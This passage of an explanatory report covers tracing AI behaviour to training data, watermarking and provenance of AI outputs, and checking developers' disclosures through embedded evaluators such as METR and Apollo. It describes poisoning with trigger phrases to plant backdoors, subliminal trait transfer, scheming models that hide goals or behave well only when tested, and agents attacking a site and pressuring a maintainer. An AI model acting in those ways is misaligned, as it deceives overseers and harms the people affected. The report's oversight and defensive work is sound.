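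In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also happens with ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. An AI judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words related to the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been instructed to love an animal.

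The student of the teacher that favoured dolphins named them as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison model did. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the effect for dolphins was still 18.1 points. Someone who read those paraphrases would probably expect the student to name dolphins less often.

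The effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving a model's original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

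This makes accidental transfer less worrying for developers who train all the weights, but it doesn't explain away the dolphin result, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Both teams mainly studied harmless preferences, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on broad misalignment through lists of numbers, so the risk may not be limited to harmless preferences such as favourite animals.

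A history of training changes would be more useful here than the text itself if it recorded which model generated the data. An investigator could then test that model for unwanted traits.

The student's weights may also contain evidence. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on several different tasks, using data from the same teacher. They looked for a change in the weights that was nearly the same for every task, since the skills needed would vary from task to task. When they exaggerated that change, the model started to mention its hidden favourite animal in unrelated conversations. The investigator doesn't need to know the trait in advance. But the method always produces a candidate change, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone has to check what that change does.

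### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker can also plant documents in the training data, which is called poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

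The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

An inspector who read a sample of the data would probably miss the poisoned documents. If documents in that model's dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and a random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 9% chance of including a poisoned one. An inspector who knew the trigger could find all the poisoned documents by searching for it, but the trigger is meant to be known only to the attacker.

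Real poisoning might be easier or harder than this. Filters might remove documents full of gibberish, and in a related experiment the effect faded somewhat when the researchers continued training on clean text. But the researchers also fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

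### When a retraining experiment is necessary

Some claims about training don't require anyone to train a new model:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The training data contained this passage | A search of all the data |
| The update made the model more sycophantic | Answers from the old and new versions to the same prompts |
| The new reward signal was necessary for the change | Retraining without that signal |
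| Two changes caused it only in combination | Versions trained with neither change, with each one and with both |
| This set of documents was necessary | Retraining without the whole set |
| Data of this kind tends to cause the behaviour | Retraining several models with that data and with a harmless equivalent |

Influence scores and text matches can help an investigator choose which documents to remove, but they can't replace the experiment. Each version needs several training runs, because chance affects the result. With 12 runs for each version, as in the study of career advice, a test of two changes would take 48 runs across four versions.

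That may be practical for a short stage of fine-tuning, but hardly anyone could repeat the pretraining of a large model 48 times. Researchers can instead experiment on a smaller model or a shorter run. Google DeepMind, for example, used a small training run to study the penalty it had accidentally applied to written reasoning. Such an experiment can show that a training change can cause a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the change did so in the original model, because results may not carry over between models or training methods. The number of documents needed to poison a model stayed about the same as models grew, but subliminal learning depended on the training method, and the most harmful examples of bad advice differed between models.

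A company that only wants to stop a behaviour may not need to know its exact cause. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days by restoring the previous version. But a regulator that wanted to restrict the use of thumbs-up ratings in training would need to know whether those ratings caused the sycophancy, and OpenAI's published account does not establish that.

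## Establishing which system or agent produced an output

OpenAI knew that GPT-4o had written the flattering answers. Someone who receives a suspicious letter or video usually starts with much less, and may have to ask whether an AI made it, which AI, and on whose behalf. Output provenance is evidence about this that comes with an output or that someone can recover from it. It has four main sources:

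| Evidence | What it records | Who can check it | What a missing record may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | A note in the file about what made or edited it | Anyone with a suitable tool | The file never had a note, or lost it |
| Statistical watermark | A pattern in the words, pixels or sound | Usually the provider and people it approves | Another company's model made it, or too little of the pattern is left |
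| Provider's lookup | Stored outputs, possibly with the customer's account | The provider | The provider kept no copy, or another system made it |
| Agent identifier | Who operates an agent, and sometimes for which customer | Whoever the agent deals with | A person acted, or an agent that had no identifier |

A missing record never proves that a person made something.

### Signed metadata

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is called a Content Credential, and checking one involves four steps:

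1. The software that makes an image writes a note, for example that an AI model generated it.
2. The software computes a fingerprint of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. The company behind the software signs the note and the fingerprint with a secret key.
4. The reader's tool checks the signature against the company's public certificate, then computes the fingerprint again.

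If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the reader knows who signed the note and that nobody has changed the image since. The reader still has to read the note, because camera manufacturers use the same standard and a valid credential may belong to an ordinary photograph.

Anthropic attaches credentials to the image files that Claude generates. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can check the credentials with a free tool. Each credential records that Claude made or processed the file, but doesn't identify the user.

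The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content calls for providers to supply signed and time-stamped metadata. The code doesn't name a technology such as C2PA, but the news standards body IPTC considers C2PA the only one that meets the description. Providers that sign the code also promise that their systems will, where feasible, keep any metadata marks already in files that users upload.

Files often lose their metadata in ordinary handling, and websites may not display it even when it survives. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video wasn't real.

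A missing mark is weaker evidence that a file is not AI-made when fewer AI-made files still have one. Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a video is AI-made. If her tools would find a mark on 60% of AI-made videos, finding none lowers that chance to about 29% (0.2 / 0.7). If they would find a mark on only 10%, finding none lowers it to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95).

### How a text watermark works

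Plain text can't carry metadata, so providers put the watermark in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey". It hardly matters which the model picks, and a long text contains many such choices.

*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) covers two watermarking methods, including the green list, which is the simplest to explain. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured ("green") tokens and the rest. It then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. Someone with the key can recompute the lists and count how many favoured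 tokens the text contains.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that doesn't favour any word overall. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words that are close in likelihood. SynthID-Text replaces that random number with one derived from the key and the preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi could later recognise the sequence.

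The software can add the watermark only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the software can't mark it. Factual passages and computer code therefore contain less of the pattern than an essay does.

A detector for Claude's watermark estimates how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't identify text from another company's model, because that company has a different key and perhaps a different method. The watermark also contains nothing about the user, so it can't show on whose behalf Claude wrote the text.

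### A worked watermark test

With the green list method, the tester turns the count of favoured tokens into a score. If γ is the share of the vocabulary that is favoured, T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of favoured tokens among them, then

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured tokens beyond what we would expect by chance, and the bottom is how much that number typically varies by chance.

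Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is favoured, and the tester counts 130 favoured tokens. The count expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Roughly one in 100,000 human texts would score this high.

If a watermark detector wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 human texts, a flag is strong evidence about a single text, but a company that tested a billion human texts would make about 10,000 false accusations. How much to trust any one accusation depends on how many watermarked texts the company also tests. If it tested a million watermarked texts and caught 90% of them, it would make 900,000 correct accusations, and only about 1% of all its accusations would be false. If it tested only 10,000 watermarked texts, it would catch 9,000, and more than half of its accusations would be false.

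The tester can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but will then miss more marked texts. Requiring 143 favoured tokens out of 200 would reduce the false alarm rate to less than one in a billion. If the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 65% on average, about half of marked texts would reach 130, but only about 3% would reach 143.

Longer texts help much more. In a text of 800 tokens, the same watermark would produce 520 favoured tokens on average, giving a z-score of about 8.5. The tester could set the threshold at 485 favoured tokens, where the false alarm rate is still about one in a billion, and catch more than 99% of marked texts.

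Watermarks can't reliably identify the source of very short texts, for the same reason. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* gives an example in which seven of eight words match the key, compared with four of eight in ordinary writing. If each word had an even chance of matching, a person's writing would match on at least seven of eight words about 3.5% of the time (9/256). The EU's code requires watermarks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, gave a different reason for this limit: watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

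The formula assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. If a slogan happens to contain favoured tokens and a person repeats it 20 times, a careless tester would count the same coincidence 20 times. Trying many detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. A text run through 100 detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering at least one.

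SynthID-Text uses a different score from the green list method, but its users face the same choice between false accusations and missed texts.

### Detection rates and adoption

Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate for Claude's watermark. Anthropic does cite an experiment in which Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on some of Gemini's answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings. This is evidence about the quality of watermarked text, but it doesn't show how often a detector would recognise such text.

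Few outsiders can measure the error rates of Anthropic's text detector, because Anthropic offers it only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers, educational organisations and independent researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own outputs. A school that wants to accuse a student on the basis of this detector should first ask for the detector's false alarm rate on texts of similar length.

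It is easier to establish which companies use watermarks. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Google and OpenAI both use SynthID on generated images. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that support text watermarks, including some it released before the EU required watermarking. Six of the older models don't mark text reliably under all settings.

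By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the marking and detection part of the EU's code, according to the European Commission. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney, which had the lowest scores in the 2025 Transparency Index, were not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that its marks are adequate.

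Even a correct watermark detection can mislead someone who takes it to mean that an AI wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with documents that look AI-written. Anthropic addressed this kind of worry two days later, saying that if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the person's and there may be too few changes to detect. This eases the worry about light proofreading, but not about translation, in which Claude chooses every word. Anthropic accepts that the watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

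### Searching a provider's own records

A provider that stores its outputs can search them for a suspicious text or image. It can store full copies or only fingerprints, which take less space and reveal less about customers. Unlike a watermark, a stored output can be linked to an account, a time and a model version, so one search may identify all three.

Suppose a bank's customers receive a forged letter at 14:20. At the bank's request, an AI provider searches its records and finds that its model wrote the same 300 words for one account at 14:05. This is very good evidence of where the letter came from, but weaker evidence of who sent it, since someone else might have used the account or copied the text. A match on a short, common sentence such as "Thank you for your patience" would be almost useless as evidence, because the model has probably written it for thousands of users.

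If the provider finds nothing, the bank learns little. The provider may have deleted the output, or the forger may have changed it enough to prevent a match. The forger may also have used another company's model, or run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no provider would have a record of it.

Lookup also works only if the provider is willing to keep records and search them. The first draft of the EU's code required fingerprints or logs "where necessary", but the final version made them optional, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains. Outsiders can't repeat the search, so they have to trust the result the provider reports.

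Checking several providers is slow because, as IPTC notes, fact-checkers have to upload an image to each company's system in turn. Under the code, providers must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could use a common service that passes each query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use, or a detector that several companies share. They could also propose another solution that works about as well.

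### Identifying an agent's operator

An agent's output may be an action, such as a booking or a change to someone's code. The person affected may care more about who operates the agent than which model it uses. An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents to the websites, people and other agents it deals with.

Suppose a travel company's agent books a hotel room for a customer. With its request, the agent could send a statement, signed by the company, that names the company and allows the agent to spend up to $300 that day. The hotel would check the signature against the company's public key and check that the booking was within the limit. It could then bill the company, or complain to it if the agent made 50 bookings by mistake. The statement could also include a code for the customer that only the company could connect to a name.

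Existing identifiers often only partly establish where an output came from. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, the agent signed its requests to websites. A website could use the signature to confirm that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not to identify the customer the agent was acting for.

The July 2026 incidents show why identifiers would be useful. Hugging Face and OpenAI had to trace the attack to OpenAI's agents from clues such as credentials and a server name, which were not meant as identifiers. During AISI's test, an agent pressured an open-source maintainer, who had no simple way to find out who was running the agent.

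Identifiers would probably not have prevented either incident, because an agent that is breaking the rules has no reason to present one. A website could refuse requests without an identifier, but that would exclude people who want to remain anonymous and agents whose operators can't afford to take part. Credentials can also be stolen, so a valid identifier shows only that someone had the operator's key, and that person is usually but not always the operator.

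European law so far deals mainly with whether people know they are dealing with an AI. The EU's transparency rules cover agents meant to interact with people or generate content, according to guidance that Uuk summarises. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* explains that the Commission's guidelines also cover how agents identify themselves. An agent could fulfil the duty to disclose that it is an AI without revealing whose it is.

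### Labelling duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) both require providers to mark AI-generated content. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start of California's law and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

| Law | Who | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, EU | Providers | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
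| Article 50, EU | Providers | Add machine-readable marks to generated audio, images, video and text | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems already on the market by then |
| Article 50, EU | Deployers | Label deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 |
| SB 942, California | Providers with over a million monthly users | Add hidden marks to images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector | August 2, 2026 |
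| AB 853, California | Large online platforms | Detect standard provenance data and show users that it exists | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 853, California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Let users include provenance data in what they record | January 1, 2028 |

The EU's transition period for older systems ended on December 2, 2026. Providers that fail to mark their outputs risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

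California's law requires more detail about which system made something. As far as feasible, the hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. An investigator could use the version to find the right model card or test result. But the law doesn't cover text, and the public detector must not reveal personal information about the user.

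The EU's rules cover text, with exceptions. Providers don't have to mark standard editing, such as spelling corrections. Deployers don't have to label AI-written articles on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed them and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that a newspaper can publish a fully AI-written article without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread may contain a watermark. The label shows readers that no editor has taken responsibility for a text, and the watermark helps people trace it. Readers who use either one to judge how much an AI contributed will often be wrong.

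### AI videos in the 2026 US elections

Visible labels depend on the cooperation of whoever publishes the content. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 political videos from the 2026 US midterm campaign that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

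The true share may be higher, because convincing AI videos are easy to miss when they don't disclose their use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project described an earlier count, in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), as a minimum.

Omitting an AI disclosure was not always illegal. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the US has no federal rule on AI in political advertising. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many ads without disclosures. Yet Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that state laws had not stopped the problem.

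The 70% figure covers only disclosures to viewers. Some of the videos may still have contained hidden watermarks, which a fact-checker with the right detector could find. Providers can add these marks without the campaign's help, so they depend less on the advertiser's honesty. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it can't reliably limit it to Europe. But the provider still has to add the mark and offer a detector, and somebody has to run the check before people vote.

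### Truth, harm, intent and cause

If all 220 videos had carried a perfect mark, viewers would have known that AI had contributed to each, but not which ones were deceptive. The same mark would have been correct on the videos in which some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage and on the one that showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a fabricated monologue.

A mark that proves human origin has the same limitation. For example, a photograph of a long queue outside a polling station could have a valid camera credential and a caption that falsely blames election officials for the delay. The credential would show that the picture is genuine and might make the false caption more convincing.

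An investigator judging harm would need to know who saw a video and what they did as a result. Identifying the tool also would not establish intent, because a comedian and a fraudster could use it to make the same fake speech, and only one might want people to believe it. A lookup that identifies the account would not show what its owner was trying to do, though the request to the model might.

Knowing which system produced an output also reveals little about why it did so. A watermark might show that Claude probably wrote a paragraph falsely accusing a doctor of fraud, but not whether the user asked for the accusation or Claude invented it. An activity log could show which happened. If Claude invented it, the doctor might also want to know whether something in the training data led Claude to do so, which would require methods for tracing outputs to training data.

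## Checking that a disclosure, test result or log is true

A watermark can help show which system wrote a text, but a developer's description of that system, a test score or a log may still be wrong. The usual way to check a record is to compare it with a more detailed one.

### Comparing a record with a finer one

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

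The public sentence was consistent with this, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader who saw only that sentence might have imagined a figure of 1.3, far below the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

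Similar comparisons are possible at each level:

| Record to check | What to compare it with | Example of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A test of the same model version | The card reports that the model refuses to write malware, but a tester gets working malware in 12 of 100 attempts |
| Score | Transcripts of the runs | The grading program marked correct actions as wrong, as in τ-Bench Airline |
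| Transcript | Records from a system the agent doesn't control | The agent reports that it finished a backup, but the storage company has no such file |

Agreement between two records is weaker evidence that they are accurate if both come from the same source. Suppose the agent's report and the storage company's record are each wrong in 5% of runs. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25% of runs (0.05²), but if the storage record just copies the agent's report, both will be wrong in 5%.

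### Where checking ends in trust

Eventually there is no more detailed record to check, and the reader has to trust whoever kept the last one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust METR, and METR had to trust Anthropic, on those points.

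Matching records are easier to trust when they come from organisations with different interests. After the July attack, Hugging Face had no obvious reason to help OpenAI look better, so where its server records matched OpenAI's transcripts, the story is very unlikely to have been invented.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR, where Cotra works, are not lying. But Cotra argues that scientists shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra also thinks most companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove.

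### Nutrition labels and the enforcement gap

The threat of punishment can also make a disclosure more believable, but only if somebody checks it. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone does to ensure its accuracy. They consider US food labelling a warning, although supporters of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model.

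The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. In 1994, it sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Even so, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Even a small sample can reveal a problem this common. If 48% of labels are wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen products all have correct labels is about 0.14% (0.52¹⁰). But there are hundreds of thousands of claims on the market, and the agency would still have to find and pursue the companies responsible for the wrong ones.

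An AI disclosure is harder to check than a food label. A laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C, but nobody can tell from a model's answers whether its developer paid data workers the amount it reported.

The EU and California also differ in how they enforce their rules on training data summaries:

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The European Commission | No named agency, but probably the attorney general under the state's Unfair Competition Law |
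| Format | An official template | Any format the developer chooses |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation |
| Private lawsuits | No explicit right to sue | Only for people who lost money because of the failure to disclose, and they cannot seek penalties |

For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be €300 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, California would have to prove 120,000 violations to reach the same amount, and a court might count an incomplete summary as only one violation.

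Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency the main responsibility for enforcement, funding it adequately, and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. They also warn that policing disclosures can take resources away from pursuing more harmful practices.

### How much access outsiders get

Outside evaluators can do some of the checking themselves. How much depends on what the developer lets them see:

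| Access | What it adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public API, the interface through which other programs use a model | Tests of the version on sale | Safeguards can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can keep samples small |
| Queries before release ("black-box") | A chance to find dangers before the public gets the model, sometimes with safeguards off | The evaluator sees only outputs and perhaps the chain of thought |
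| Some of the internals ("grey-box") | Details such as the probability the model gave each token | These can reveal the model's size and design |
| All the internals ("white-box") | Reading activations and training the model further, which can expose sandbagging | Greater risk that someone steals or tampers with the model |
| Training data and earlier versions | Evidence of what training rewarded and when a behaviour appeared | It exposes some of the developer's most valuable methods |
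| Staff-like access | Interviews, internal documents and a chance to discover which records exist | The developer may restrict what the evaluator publishes |

The terms for access to the model come from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats time and information about the model separately, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the other. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, fix faults and repeat runs.

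The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little information may be enough for a minor update. They would want grey-box access and substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when a decision to deploy the model depends on the result.

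### Why tests of the final version may come too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. This argument is more convincing for the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on, since the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

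A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Testing the model alone can't reveal those procedures, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it is being tested.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. A scheming model would escape detection only if it avoided obviously bad actions while people could stop it and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version of the model might have been clumsier or easier to understand, so Apollo wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training as well as the training data.

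Apollo also wants developers to record what they did whenever they saw bad behaviour in training. For example, a developer might find alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be reasonable, but the effect of doing it 20 times may be hard to distinguish from training the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its reasoning. An auditor who inspected each dataset separately could easily miss that cumulative effect.

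Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain. It also intends to carry out assessments during training, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in real use, which makes the method hard to test. But the assessments could run alongside training and needn't delay a release, so they seem worth trying even if Apollo is wrong about scheming.

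### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started working this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

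METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

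METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can examine some of the figures behind this estimate. Anthropic's own capability index gave a factor of 1.9, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

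Readers can't examine most of the important evidence, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Redaction on this scale can be avoided. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

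A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain its redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

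METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports without working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of a February report. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A reviewer can therefore achieve a good deal by reading documents, but one who works inside the company has a better chance of finding a record that nobody thought to mention.

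### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internals of models in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
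| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

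Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one agreement in detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw chains of thought, and examine selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides whether they get any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

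OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask the assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's six-person team has four months and will publish two reports.

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer says that a team ignored an alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the alert records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

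Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious gap because an unreleased model played a part in the Hugging Face attack. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but is part of the same organisation.

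Money could also compromise independence. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI pays for computing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate models at Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

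### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about losing valuable information. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as the design of a training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting downloads, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect an idea once an evaluator has learned it.

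Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. A malicious evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that few outside organisations can yet do these evaluations rigorously and securely.

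Other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors see confidential figures before investors do, and chip factories handle the designs of competing customers. Apollo suggests that developers start with an old training run, whose secrets are worth less, or share only the training data used between two saved versions of a model that behave very differently.

The developers' concerns seem reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact. A developer could address this by giving the unredacted report to an outside body that can keep secrets, such as a regulator.

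### Making logs harder to change

An altered log can mislead even an evaluator with excellent access. Append-only storage makes logs harder to alter because it allows new entries but not edits or deletions. An administrator may be able to turn off that protection, so a hash chain is also useful for detecting changes.

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

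hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

As a toy example, suppose the entries are 12, 5 and 30. We calculate each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the hashes are 12, 89 and 71. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the hashes become 12, 90 and 78. The last hash changes even though the last entry is the same. Real hash functions are far more complex, so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash.

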